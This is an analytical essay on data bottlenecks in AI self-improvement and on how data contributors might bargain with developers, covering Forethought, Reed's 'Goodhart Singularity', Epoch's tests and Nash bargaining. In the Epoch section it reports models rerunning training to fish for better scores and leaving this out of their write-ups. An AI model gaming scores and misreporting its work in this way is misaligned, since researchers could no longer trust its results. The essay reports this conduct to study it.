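Developers have mostly improved their data by finding better human material. They filter out poor web pages and pay experts for demonstrations. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its Project Mercury. These methods bring the data closer to what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the best that developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have built. Data at that ceiling is better than a good undergraduate's demonstration but worse than a future superintelligence's would be.

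Once AI performs as well as the best human data, there is no better data to collect, so AI has to generate it. It can think about a problem for much longer than usual and train on the result, though this uses scarce computing power. It can also practise on tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in both ways.

People can still contribute to tasks they couldn't do themselves. An engineer who could not design a bridge with 20% less steel may know how to test whether someone else's design would stand up. Forethought makes the same point about experts who build training tasks they couldn't solve. Their help remains useful until AI is also better than they are at choosing tests and judging the results.

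Forethought suspects that the ceiling will slow progress only a little. It reasons that data in many fields has been getting closer to the ceiling for years, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling can't matter much. Forethought calls this plausible but gives no measurements, so the argument is more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating the size of the effect.

### Techniques without textbooks

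The second brake comes from AI's own inventions. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If AI invents a successor, no such material will exist for it. Models may then be worse at research with the new technique than with the old one. Forethought calls the effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

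AI could write a paper about its invention and add it to the next model's training text. But a model learns much less from a single paper than a person does, because models need many varied examples. To replace the missing literature, AI would have to produce a large body of explanations, exercises and code, and synthetic text often works less well without human text alongside it. Developers could avoid promising techniques that are too expensive to teach, which would also slow progress.

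A reader commented on Forethought's analysis that research taste has to be updated as the field changes, so a system that needs many examples to learn it may lose it whenever the field moves on. If so, AI might need to learn roughly as efficiently as people before rapid self-improvement could begin. Forethought expects AI to reach that efficiency only late in the process.

### Is the handicap the same at every step?

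Forethought mainly replies that both problems make every step harder by about the same amount. In its example, without them, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With them, the steps would take six months and one and a half months. Each step takes 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the whole process take more than twice as long.

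The arithmetic is right if the handicap stays constant. In this example, the handicap could also grow a good deal, because progress would keep speeding up unless the second step took at least six times as long as planned. But the example assumes very strong acceleration to begin with.

A less dramatic case is more revealing. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 78% more research effort than the one before, and that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling then takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or 89%, as long. If the first takes one month without a handicap, the times for later doublings depend heavily on how the handicap changes:

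| Doubling | No handicap | Always 50% longer | Handicap grows to twice as long by the fourth doubling, then stays there | Handicap grows by 15% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 month | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| Seventh | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Tenth | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1.24 |

In the last column, a handicap that grows by only 15% per doubling is enough to make progress slow down. So the equal-handicap argument is safe if AI progress would otherwise speed up sharply, but fragile if it would speed up only slightly.

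There are reasons to expect the difficulty to grow somewhat. The first technique AI invents may resemble the Transformer, so most human writing about machine learning would still apply. A fifth or tenth invention may have little in common with it. But this source of difficulty stops growing once none of the old literature is relevant. The third column roughly shows that case, in which progress slows for a while and then speeds up again.

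Other changes could shrink the handicap. In Forethought's more detailed account, it disappears for good once AI can learn new ideas without a large human literature. This differs from Forethought's summary, in which every new technique brings a similar handicap. If the detailed account is right, AI could stop needing human explanations at that point.

Limited computing for experiments and the months it can take to train a new model could also stop the acceleration, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds plausible ways around both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that the need for computing cuts the returns to research by about a factor of three, which would leave them too low for progress to accelerate. It also proposes experiments that isolate the role of data in software gains, which could show how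 much of the past trend depended on better human data.

### A thousand people for four months

In the third phase, AI would need to learn thousands of jobs that its developers had not trained it for. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would give AI 300 years of experience in that job within four months.

Someone who works 1,800 hours a year works about 600 hours in four months. A thousand people would therefore record 600,000 hours, or 333 working years, so the estimate is about right. Those hours equal just over eight 40-year careers, or 68 years of continuous video.

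Recordings of 1,000 people working for four months cover about as many working years as eight full careers, but they don't capture the same experience. No four-month recording shows the whole of a year-long project, and one made from May to August doesn't show a shop at Christmas. An emergency that happens once in ten working years would appear about 33 times, but one that happens once in 1,000 working years would have only a 28% chance of appearing at all. The full results of some work, such as choosing which trees to cut down or teaching a child to read, may not be visible for years.

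Other jobs don't fit the method well:

- Some have far fewer than 1,000 people in them. Forethought says AI would have to shadow the one person who does a highly specific job, as an apprentice would.
- A head camera doesn't record how hard a physiotherapist presses, or what a mechanic feels through a spanner.
- In therapy or diplomacy, the other people in the room may refuse to let anyone record them, or may talk differently if they agree.

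The estimate also depends on how efficiently AI will learn. Forethought says today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If a system needed 100,000 times as much material as a person, 600,000 hours would teach it what a person learns in six hours. A model that already has useful knowledge would do better than that, but the calculation shows why the plan needs a much better learning method as well as cameras.

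Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that a teenager needs something like 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while the driverless-car company Waymo needed vastly more. It also reports Tom Reed's doubts about a larger version of Forethought's plan, in which everyone at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would wear a camera and explain their work. He expects that the first months of recordings would not be enough and that the first attempt to use them would fail. He thinks small problems like these could add several years.

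### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

Reed (2026), a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the opposing case in full in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He accepts that AI may automate AI research, but denies that it could then quickly become superhuman at everything else from inside a data centre.

Reed argues that AI systems become good at things they can practise, and that most human work leaves no record to practise on. The internet contains the actual work of programming, but for running a company or negotiating with an armed group, it mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary without showing it any games.

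He also asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to reach today's level. He thinks most other work now lacks data in the same way, and better sample efficiency doesn't help where there are no samples to learn from.

Simulations might provide the missing practice, but Reed gives two reasons to doubt it. The first is that an isolated system has no way to check whether it is really improving. On SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A system trained against such graders could keep raising its score without doing better work. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

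His other reason is that some information doesn't exist until people act, so a simulator can't look it up, however intelligent it is. Nobody else knows what a new product is worth to customers until they can buy it, and the customers may not know either. Reed takes this idea from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, who argued that markets produce knowledge that a central planner could not collect in advance.

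Forethought replies that Reed's side confuses a trained model with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method works for both. AI could develop learning methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different ones, such as accounting software or a complicated video game, and keep the methods that transfer. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah without being tested on modern work, yet people can learn string theory.

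The AlphaZero example supports both sides. The method transferred, but the program still had to play millions of games of each kind, under rules that determined exactly who won. Evolution also tested brains in the real world over a very long time. A general learning method would reduce the practice a system needs in a new job, but wouldn't eliminate it.

So the disagreement is partly about quantity. A capable new employee doesn't know a company's customers either, but usually learns enough within months. Reed's argument about markets shows that AI would have to learn from customers too, but not whether this would take a week or ten years. For that, he relies on the claim, which researchers can test, that nobody can develop a very efficient learning method without a wide range of real problems.

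### Contact with people or contact with the world

Even if Reed is right, people may not be the ones who supply what AI needs. A few hypothetical examples show the difference.

| What the system needs to find out | What can provide the answer | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a battery still works after 1,000 charges | A laboratory | Nobody, if the developer owns the laboratory |
| Whether a drone can fly in a storm | Test flights | Whoever controls the airspace |
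| Whether diners like a new menu | Diners | Each diner, though others could take their place |
| How one hospital hands over patients at night | That hospital's staff and records | The hospital, and perhaps its staff |

The first two rows show a need for experiments. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026) describes a similar limit, the "Embodied Bottleneck", which means that AI can't run real-world experiments faster than the physical world allows. This limit could delay AI for years without giving contributors anything to sell.

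Reed acknowledges that developers could bypass existing businesses by building their own factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, or by running their own restaurants. He thinks this would be slow and expensive. Developers would still need workers, but they could choose whom to hire and make recording a condition of the job.

He concludes that data-holders have much more power than they realise, and cites Ukraine as one that is using it. Most of these data-holders are companies and governments, and the workers whose skills are recorded in the data may have no say.

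### People and AI improving together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta's research laboratory FAIR make a different argument for keeping people involved. They propose that developers build AI to do research with people instead of replacing them. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and check results together, and each would get better at the work.

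They argue that this would be faster because people and AI are good at different things. Past breakthroughs took many failed attempts and often combined new data with new methods, so an AI partner that improves people's research could speed up the next one. They think it would also be safer because people could change direction at each stage. They criticise Silver and Sutton's plan for systems that learn from their own experience because it leaves people fewer chances to intervene.

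Weston and Foerster present their argument about speed as temporary. They say collaboration will be faster because AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself, and they expect AI to surpass people at every measured task in the long run. When they describe people as a permanently "necessary" part of decisions, they are describing what they want society to choose. A company or government could require human involvement for safety long after AI stopped needing it, but people would then be needed because a rule required them.

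Forethought's estimates suggest that the temporary need for people could still be large at AI-human parity. Forethought defines parity as the point where a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its people. It guesses that the two together could supply ten times as much research effort as either alone. It estimates that this would make software progress only about three times as fast, because progress also depends on computing. By that estimate, if the company then sent its researchers home, software progress would fall by about two thirds.

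OpenAI's account of using AI in its own research also suggests that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The remaining human work becomes more important to the schedule even as there is less of it. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go at most ten times as fast. If AI did 99%, the limit would be a hundred times.

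In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows the benefit of a better model, but to find out how much the people contributed, researchers also have to compare their results with those of the same model working alone.

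These cases all involve a fairly small number of skilled researchers, many of whom work for the developers. OpenAI's continuing need for research managers gives no bargaining power to a chemist whose papers helped train a model.

### Can AI discover a method people discovered?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has run one of the best tests of how far AI can improve itself without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked models to invent a training technique that would match one from a recent human paper. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to improve on.

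On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that came from outside the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this smaller gain by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all, so someone had to check everything before using the results. The models improved the score without improving the method, which is a small example of what Reed fears.

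The test is biased against AI. Epoch chose SDPO, a human idea, after it had already succeeded, and many human researchers would also fail to find something as good with the same time and equipment. It would be fairer to compare AI with a group of people working under the same conditions. One technique is also too few to show how AI performs across the whole field.

The follow-up tests are better evidence about the paradigm tax. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and in another experiment Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original result. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Knowing about a new technique was not enough to use it well, as Forethought predicts when a technique has one paper and no large literature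 behind it. But the models might also have struggled with an equally difficult old technique, so someone would need to test that too.

AI does much better when the goal is a number that a program can measure. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents improve the training of a small language model. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 training steps, when the best claimed record was 2,600. AI agents have since beaten human experts at this kind of task. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas in a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, while Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 had mostly adjusted the length of the training schedule.

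Open-ended research is different because the researcher also has to decide what is worth measuring. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that agents are currently limited by a lack of creativity and judgement, and suggests that data from real-world experiments could become another limit. These limits may not last long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

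Epoch has also tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones named in its title. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do this work without people.

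### Is AI learning from less?

Much of Forethought's case depends on sample efficiency, and the evidence is encouraging for small models. In a contest called Slowrun, teams train a model on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on computing, and the lowest loss wins. *q0* (2026) starts with a baseline that already does as well as a standard set of models did with a billion tokens, a tenfold reduction in data before the paper's own improvements.

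The size of the saving depends on the baseline. The standard models did very badly with 100 million tokens, reaching a loss of 4.73, compared with 3.05 for a billion. Kim and colleagues used a different baseline and estimated a 5.17-fold saving. Neither result shows that a developer with trillions of tokens could discard 90% of them.

A tenfold saving is also small compared with the gap between models and people. If models use 100,000 times as many tokens as a person, a tenfold improvement still leaves them using 10,000 times as many. Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, and Reed thinks the record is weak. Forethought also hopes for progress by other routes, including models that learn while they work, without any change to their parameters.

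Researchers are also trying to replace some of the human text used in pretraining with material that nobody wrote. In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues trained a model on artificial formal languages before showing it any English, and it then needed about a third less natural text to reach the same loss. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) applies the idea of learning without human examples to pretraining. Such methods could teach a model to recognise patterns before it reads any human text, but not what English words mean.

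Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training tasks for leading AI developers, told Transformer that a lack of human experts severely limits the work. The company needs specialists who can trick AI systems into following hidden instructions, and good ones are scarce. He thinks this could change, but that anyone who moves too fast now will "just produce slop". Because his company sells this work, he benefits if it stays difficult, but he also sees where automation fails.

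### Observations that would show a change

Developers' total spending is a poor guide to whether they will keep needing human data, because a company can spend more on experts while needing less of their work for each skill its AI learns. Several more specific observations would help.

- **Hours of human work for each new job.** Suppose a developer needs 600,000 hours of recordings to teach a model one office job and 500 hours to teach it the tenth. It has probably found a learning method that transfers, and the need is falling. If the tenth takes as long as the first, Reed's account looks better.

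- **Learning a technique from one paper.** Researchers could invent a technique after a model's training ends, then compare what the model does with a single paper, with 1,000 explanations written by AI, and with 1,000 written by people. If the AI explanations work as well as the human ones, developers can pay the paradigm tax with computing. A persistent advantage for the human ones would show a continuing need for people who explain things.

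- **The gap between teams and AI alone.** In chess, people once improved the play of the programs they worked with, but today's strongest programs gain little from a human partner. The same would have happened in AI research if people stopped improving the results even on open-ended questions, with independent judges and equal computing.

- **Skill before deployment.** If a model trained only in simulations performs well in its first week at an unfamiliar company, it needed little contact with that kind of work. If models become good at a job only after thousands of customers have used them for it, contact matters a great deal. Researchers would then have to check whether the useful signal came from people's judgements or from sensors and machines.

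- **Progress with data held fixed.** Laboratories could apply each year's new training methods to the same old collection of text. If the models keep improving quickly, the methods deserve the credit. If most of the improvement disappears, developers still depend on better data, and the next thing to find out is how much of it people made.

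## How to work out whether a need gives bargaining power

Even if a developer needs people for decades, it may pay them very little. What each side gets from a deal depends on what both would do without one, and economists have a standard way to work this out.

### Splitting the gain from a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational parties would divide the gain from an agreement. He showed that a few mild conditions leave only one answer. For example, the parties must not waste anything, and parties in identical positions must get identical shares. When they are dividing money, each gets the value of its outside option plus half of whatever the deal adds. For a contributor selling data to a developer, the price is

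$$p = c + \frac{v - d - c}{2}$$

Here $v$ is what the developer would earn with the data, $d$ is what it would earn from its best alternative, and $c$ is what the contributor could get for the same effort elsewhere.

Suppose a translator offers a developer a set of legal translations. The developer would earn $50,000 with them and $30,000 with the next-best set, and the translator could earn $4,000 from other work. The deal therefore makes the two of them $16,000 better off in total. If they split that gain equally, the price is $4,000 plus $8,000, or $12,000. If the next-best set improves until the developer could earn $45,000 with it, the price falls to $4,500. At $47,000 there is no deal, because the translations would add only $3,000, which is less than the translator could earn elsewhere.

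If the developer's business doubles, and it would now earn $100,000 with the translations and $80,000 without them, the price is still $12,000. Only the difference between the two figures affects the price, so a contributor can't judge their bargaining position from how rich the developer is.

The 40 radiologists in the earlier example could get at most $400,000 by holding out. Under Nash's solution they get half of that, $200,000, or $5,000 each.

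The two sides can expect to split the gain equally only if they can wait equally well. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed talks in which the parties take turns to make offers and both lose by delay, and found that the party that loses less gets more. If the contributor loses three times as large a share of the gain as the developer does with each week of delay, the contributor ends up with about a quarter of it. A developer can usually keep selling its current model while it negotiates. Katya, the content marketer who was counting on her pay from Mercor to rent a flat, could not wait in the same way.

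### Ten million contributors

The same reasoning shows how a developer can depend completely on a group whose members have almost no power. In an invented case, ten million people supply all the writing for a model worth $100 billion. They are equally useful, the developer has no other source, and the model's value depends on the number of contributors, $n$, as follows:

$$V(n) = \$100\text{ billion} \times \left(\frac{n}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{0.1}$$

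The small exponent means each extra person adds less than the one before. The last column of the table applies Nash's solution, assuming the strikers bargain as one group and have no better use for their writing.

| Contributors who leave | Value of the model without them | Developer's loss per striker | What each striker can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Almost $100 billion | $1,000 | $500 |
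| 1% | $99.9 billion | $1,000 | $500 |
| Half | $93.3 billion | $1,340 | $670 |
| 90% | $79.4 billion | $2,290 | $1,140 |
| All | Nothing | $10,000 | $5,000 |

If all ten million people settle separately for $500 each, the developer pays $5 billion and keeps $95 billion, although it would have nothing without them. Each person's marginal value is $1,000, so their marginal values add up to $10 billion, a tenth of what the model is worth. The other $90 billion can't be attributed to any one person, and the developer keeps it unless people bargain together.

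The $500 figure assumes that everyone else has already signed, which makes each person look as dispensable as possible. The Shapley value, another way of dividing a joint product, instead averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. It gives people about $909 each if they act separately. If all ten million form a single union, it gives them $5,000 each, as Nash's solution does.

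A union of five million people gets its members only about a third more than they would get alone. Most of the benefit comes when the last few people join, and they also have the best reason to stay out. Once 90% have left, each person who returns adds about $7,900 to the model's value, so the developer could offer the first few to return more than the $5,000 each person would get from a complete strike.

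The formula values a model built from the work of only 1,000 people at $40 billion, which is too high because 1,000 people could not write enough to train a large model. A real strike might therefore start to harm the developer with fewer strikers than the formula implies. The exponent is also a guess, because experiments on training data measure prediction errors, and nobody has a reliable way to convert those errors into revenue. With an exponent of 0.3, one refusal would cost the developer $3,000, and a strike by half the contributors would cost it $3,755 per striker.

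### When the developer keeps the archive

The example so far assumes that strikers can withdraw their old writing, but usually they can't. Suppose the developer keeps everything it has and the strike stops only next year's writing, which would have added 10% to the collection and raised the model's value from $100 billion to $100.96 billion. A complete strike by ten million people now costs the developer $960 million, or $96 per person, compared with $10,000 per person before.

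This estimate treats new writing only as additional data, but some of it is valuable because it is new. If the model also lost 3% of its value by knowing nothing about the past year, the strike would cost another $3 billion, or $300 per person. Most of the remaining bargaining power would then come from the people who report events and document new software, and they could hold a much smaller strike of their own.

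### Ten experts

Now suppose a specialist model is worth $100 million, a thousandth as much, and ten experts supply its data. With the same exponent, a single refusal costs the developer about $1.05 million, roughly a thousand times the loss from one refusal among the ten million. The ten experts can also meet and agree on a price.

Small numbers alone don't give people bargaining power, though. If all ten know the same things and any one of them could do the whole job, the developer loses nothing if nine refuse, and the tenth will get little more than the going rate for their time. If each knows a different step and the model fails when any step is missing, a single refusal costs the developer the full $100 million.

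That much power can hurt the people who have it. If a project is worth $100 million and ten experts each ask for $20 million, their demands total $200 million and the project collapses. In this case the developer might also prefer to deal with a union, because a single negotiator has no reason to ask for more than the whole project is worth.

### The 0.06% argument

Meta's lawyers used marginal value as an argument in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued the company for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. According to Vincent's *One book is worth "0.06%" benchmark points to AI*, an expert witness for Meta estimated that a single book changed benchmark scores by less than 0.06%, which he called "no different from noise". Meta argued in its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that each book adds so little that no market in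 books for training could form.

One book may well add only 0.06 percentage points to a model's score, but that is far less than a benchmark can usually detect. On a test of 10,000 questions where a model gets half right, chance alone typically moves the score by about half a percentage point. Multiplying 0.06 by the number of books doesn't give their combined effect either, because at that rate about 1,700 books would take a model from zero to a perfect score.

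Nick Vincent, who co-wrote *Data Leverage*, answered a similar claim by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no…* (2024). He agreed that, for most people, removing their work alone would have almost no effect on a model. But he pointed out that this rules out bargaining power only if creators can never organise, because model production would more or less stop if everybody refused to let their work be used.

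The evidence in the case also showed that books matter as a group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that books make especially valuable training data because they are long, consistent and well written. One Meta employee called them the "best resources we can think of". Internal documents disclosed in the case describe experiments in which Llama's benchmark scores rose notably after Meta added pirated books to its training data.

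Measured value also depends on the test. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) compared several companies' models on books inside and outside Books3, a collection of pirated books, and reported gains of roughly 21% to 23% for some models. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that this result depends on a very narrow definition of performance. Both could be right, because a book may greatly improve a model's answers about that book without visibly improving its score on a general benchmark. The book's value to the developer therefore depends partly on how many customers will ask about it.

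Meta's better argument was that licensing deals would cost too much to arrange. Authors usually hold the rights to license their books for AI training, so a developer might have to negotiate hundreds of thousands of separate deals. If a book is worth $100 to the developer and a contract costs $300 to arrange, no deal makes sense, even if a million such books together would be very valuable. An organisation that licensed all the books at once would remove most of that cost, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that none existed for these rights.

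Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, about 0.02% of the $460 billion it forecast, at the low end, for ten years of generative AI revenue. It then downloaded a pirate library, confirmed that the library held most of the works certain publishers had to offer, and dropped the talks. The books were as useful as before, but Meta could now get them free without a deal, so in Nash's terms $d$ had risen almost to $v$.

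A right to refuse matters so much because it can remove that alternative. The judge ruled for Meta in June 2025. He held that these authors had no legal claim to the market for licensing training data, and had brought no evidence for the more promising argument that AI-written books would crowd out their own. He did not base the ruling on how little one book adds. He thought many developers would need permission in other cases, and called it "ridiculous" to suggest this would stop the technology. Five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

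### Data that gives other people away

The price of a contributor's data can fall even when nobody copies the data, because other people's data may reveal the same things. *Too Much Data*, by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, first published in 2019, models a platform that buys personal data from users who care about privacy. When one user sells, the platform also learns about similar users. Those users then have less privacy left to protect, so they will sell for less.

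Suppose two neighbours' tastes have a correlation of 0.9. In a simple statistical model, one neighbour's data lets the platform predict 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in the other's tastes. If the second neighbour would have wanted $100 to give up all their privacy, they would accept $19 once the first has sold, because they have only 19% of it left to sell. The same applies to the first neighbour if the second has sold. With a correlation close to 1, the platform can buy both sets of data for almost nothing, although both neighbours would have preferred that neither sell.

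When a deal imposes a cost on outsiders, economists call that cost an externality. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that when these externalities are strong in a data market, prices are low and people share too much data. They also explore a scheme in which an intermediary removes the information that one person's data reveals about others.

Their model is about privacy, but something similar happens with skills. When one lawyer writes a grading rule on non-compete clauses, the developer has less need for the same rule from anyone else. The lawyer may also help to build a program that lowers the pay of every employment lawyer in the country. If the program costs 50,000 lawyers $100 a year each, they lose $5 million a year in total. But the lawyer who wrote the rule weighs the $1,200 fee against a personal loss of only $100 a year, so each lawyer can sensibly accept an offer that the profession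 as a whole would refuse.

Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of free services that belongs to whoever collects it. They proposed treating it as labour instead, so that people could expect pay and take pride in doing the work well, which might also improve the data. They thought contributors would need organisations like trade unions to bargain for them, because a few large buyers can hold prices down.

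Classifying data as labour doesn't raise its marginal value. In the example of ten million contributors, a perfectly competitive market would pay each person $1,000, and any more would have to come from joint bargaining or the law. But marginal value needn't keep falling as it does there. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who made a longer case for data as labour in *Radical Markets* (2018), argued that large amounts of data let systems move on to harder problems, so extra data that doesn't improve results on an easy task can still improve them on a harder one.

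### Knowledge that stays with its holder

A person has a stronger bargaining position if a developer or employer can't separate the person's knowledge from the person. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) analyses what happens to that position when AI can record such knowledge. It applies Hayek's argument about central planners, which Reed also uses, to companies.

One of their examples is a chain café whose manager knows what the neighbourhood likes. Suppose the café earns $100,000 a year with both the manager's knowledge and the chain's support, and the manager could earn nothing elsewhere. Nash's solution gives very different results depending on who holds what.

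| Who owns the café | Where the knowledge is | Earnings without a deal | Manager's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | In the manager's head | Manager $60,000, chain nothing | $80,000 |
| The chain | In the manager's head | Nothing for either | $50,000 |
| The chain | In the chain's AI system | Manager nothing, chain $90,000 | $5,000 |

The manager does best by also owning the café, because knowledge of local tastes is worth little without a café to use it in. A manager who doesn't own the café can still bargain for half of what it earns. Once the chain's system has the knowledge, the manager has almost nothing to bargain with, even if the café still sells the same cakes.

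Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask which arrangement produces the most in total, since people put less effort into learning if someone else will collect the reward. They prove that as long as the knowledge can't leave the manager's head, total output is higher when the manager also owns the café. Recording removes that advantage. In their model with two managers, central ownership is then certain to be better if

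$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

where λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of that return a manager could get alone. If managers could get 20% alone, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60%.

Even a head office that has all the information may be unable to use it. In a version of the model with 100 cafés and the same 20%, λ must be above 2.4 for head office to be sure of beating local ownership if it can keep track of only 50 cafés, but only above 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100. AI therefore weakens local managers in two ways, by recording what they know and by helping head office use it.

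Some of this happened before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present such trends as consistent with their argument. But cheap transport and bulk buying also helped large chains, so we can't tell from the retail figures how much of the increase came from recording what managers knew.

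They also list reasons why people on the spot may keep some control. One, which they expect to weaken as AI improves, is that people still tend to do better in rare situations with little data, and at reading faces or handling objects. Laws can also require a licensed doctor or pilot to make a decision, and customers may want a human judge or therapist. The legal requirements could last much longer, since a licence stays valid even when a machine gets better at the job.

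The manager should bargain before the recording starts, because afterwards the chain has no reason to pay for what it already holds. A one-off fee should cover the income the manager will lose in later years, not just the hours spent being recorded. At a 5% discount rate, a loss of $45,000 a year for ten years is equivalent to about $350,000 today. If local tastes change quickly, the manager will soon know something new and can bargain again, unless the chain is allowed to keep recording.

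### Companies that guard their data

Companies can often bargain better than individuals because they hold a lot of data in one place and can restrict access to it. Meta drew this contrast when it argued that the authors had no market. A large news publisher can license decades of articles in a single negotiation, and Reddit can offer huge numbers of conversations. Developers may pay for access to legal opinions that are free of copyright if someone has organised them well. A company with private records can therefore have bargaining power that copyright would not give it.

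An insurer may have good reasons to keep its claims records private. They could help a developer sell a competing service, and the insurer's customers may not have agreed to share their details. But the insurer may still sell the records because it needs the cash, because they are going out of date, because it wants a model that is good at insurance, or because it fears that a competitor will sell first.

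That fear can be enough by itself. Suppose two insurers hold similar records. The first set a developer buys is worth $10 million to it, and the second adds $1 million. With either set, the developer can launch a service that costs each insurer $6 million in profits. If both sell, they get at most $11 million between them and lose $12 million, so they would do better if both refused.

But if one refuses, the other can sell for $8 million and come out $2 million ahead. If one sells, the other has already lost its $6 million, so any payment leaves it better off. Each therefore has a reason to sell, whether or not its rival does. The developer can play them off against each other, as the platform does with the two neighbours. Competition law may forbid the insurers from agreeing to refuse together.

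An insurer with this kind of power could even sell records of how its claims handlers make decisions and use the money to replace the handlers.

### The intelligence curse

Whole populations bargain too, though seldom explicitly and mostly with things other than data. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and companies need staff and customers. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that how well people are treated depends heavily on those needs, and that they may be treated worse once the needs are gone. If AI does the work, governments and companies will have less reason to pay for schools, salaries or hospitals.

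The intelligence curse takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals has less need for a healthy, educated population to tax. Drago's earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, gives two reasons why powerful organisations care about ordinary people: people bring in money, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting.

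The first reason works like the developer's outside option. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year in tax, $80 billion of it from ordinary people's wages and spending. A complete general strike could cost it that $80 billion. If AI companies later pay $90 billion of the same total, a strike could cost the government at most $10 billion, and it could lose far more if the companies moved abroad.

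Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil in this respect. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler has some reason to develop other industries. The ruler also still needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. AI would keep improving, and with robots it could do those jobs too. They also doubt that demand for human workers would save people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but governments would have less reason to fund schools, and parents might have no income to pay fees.

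Their own examples show that oil money doesn't determine how a state treats its people. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither country was a democracy, and each had a single ruler for almost the whole period.

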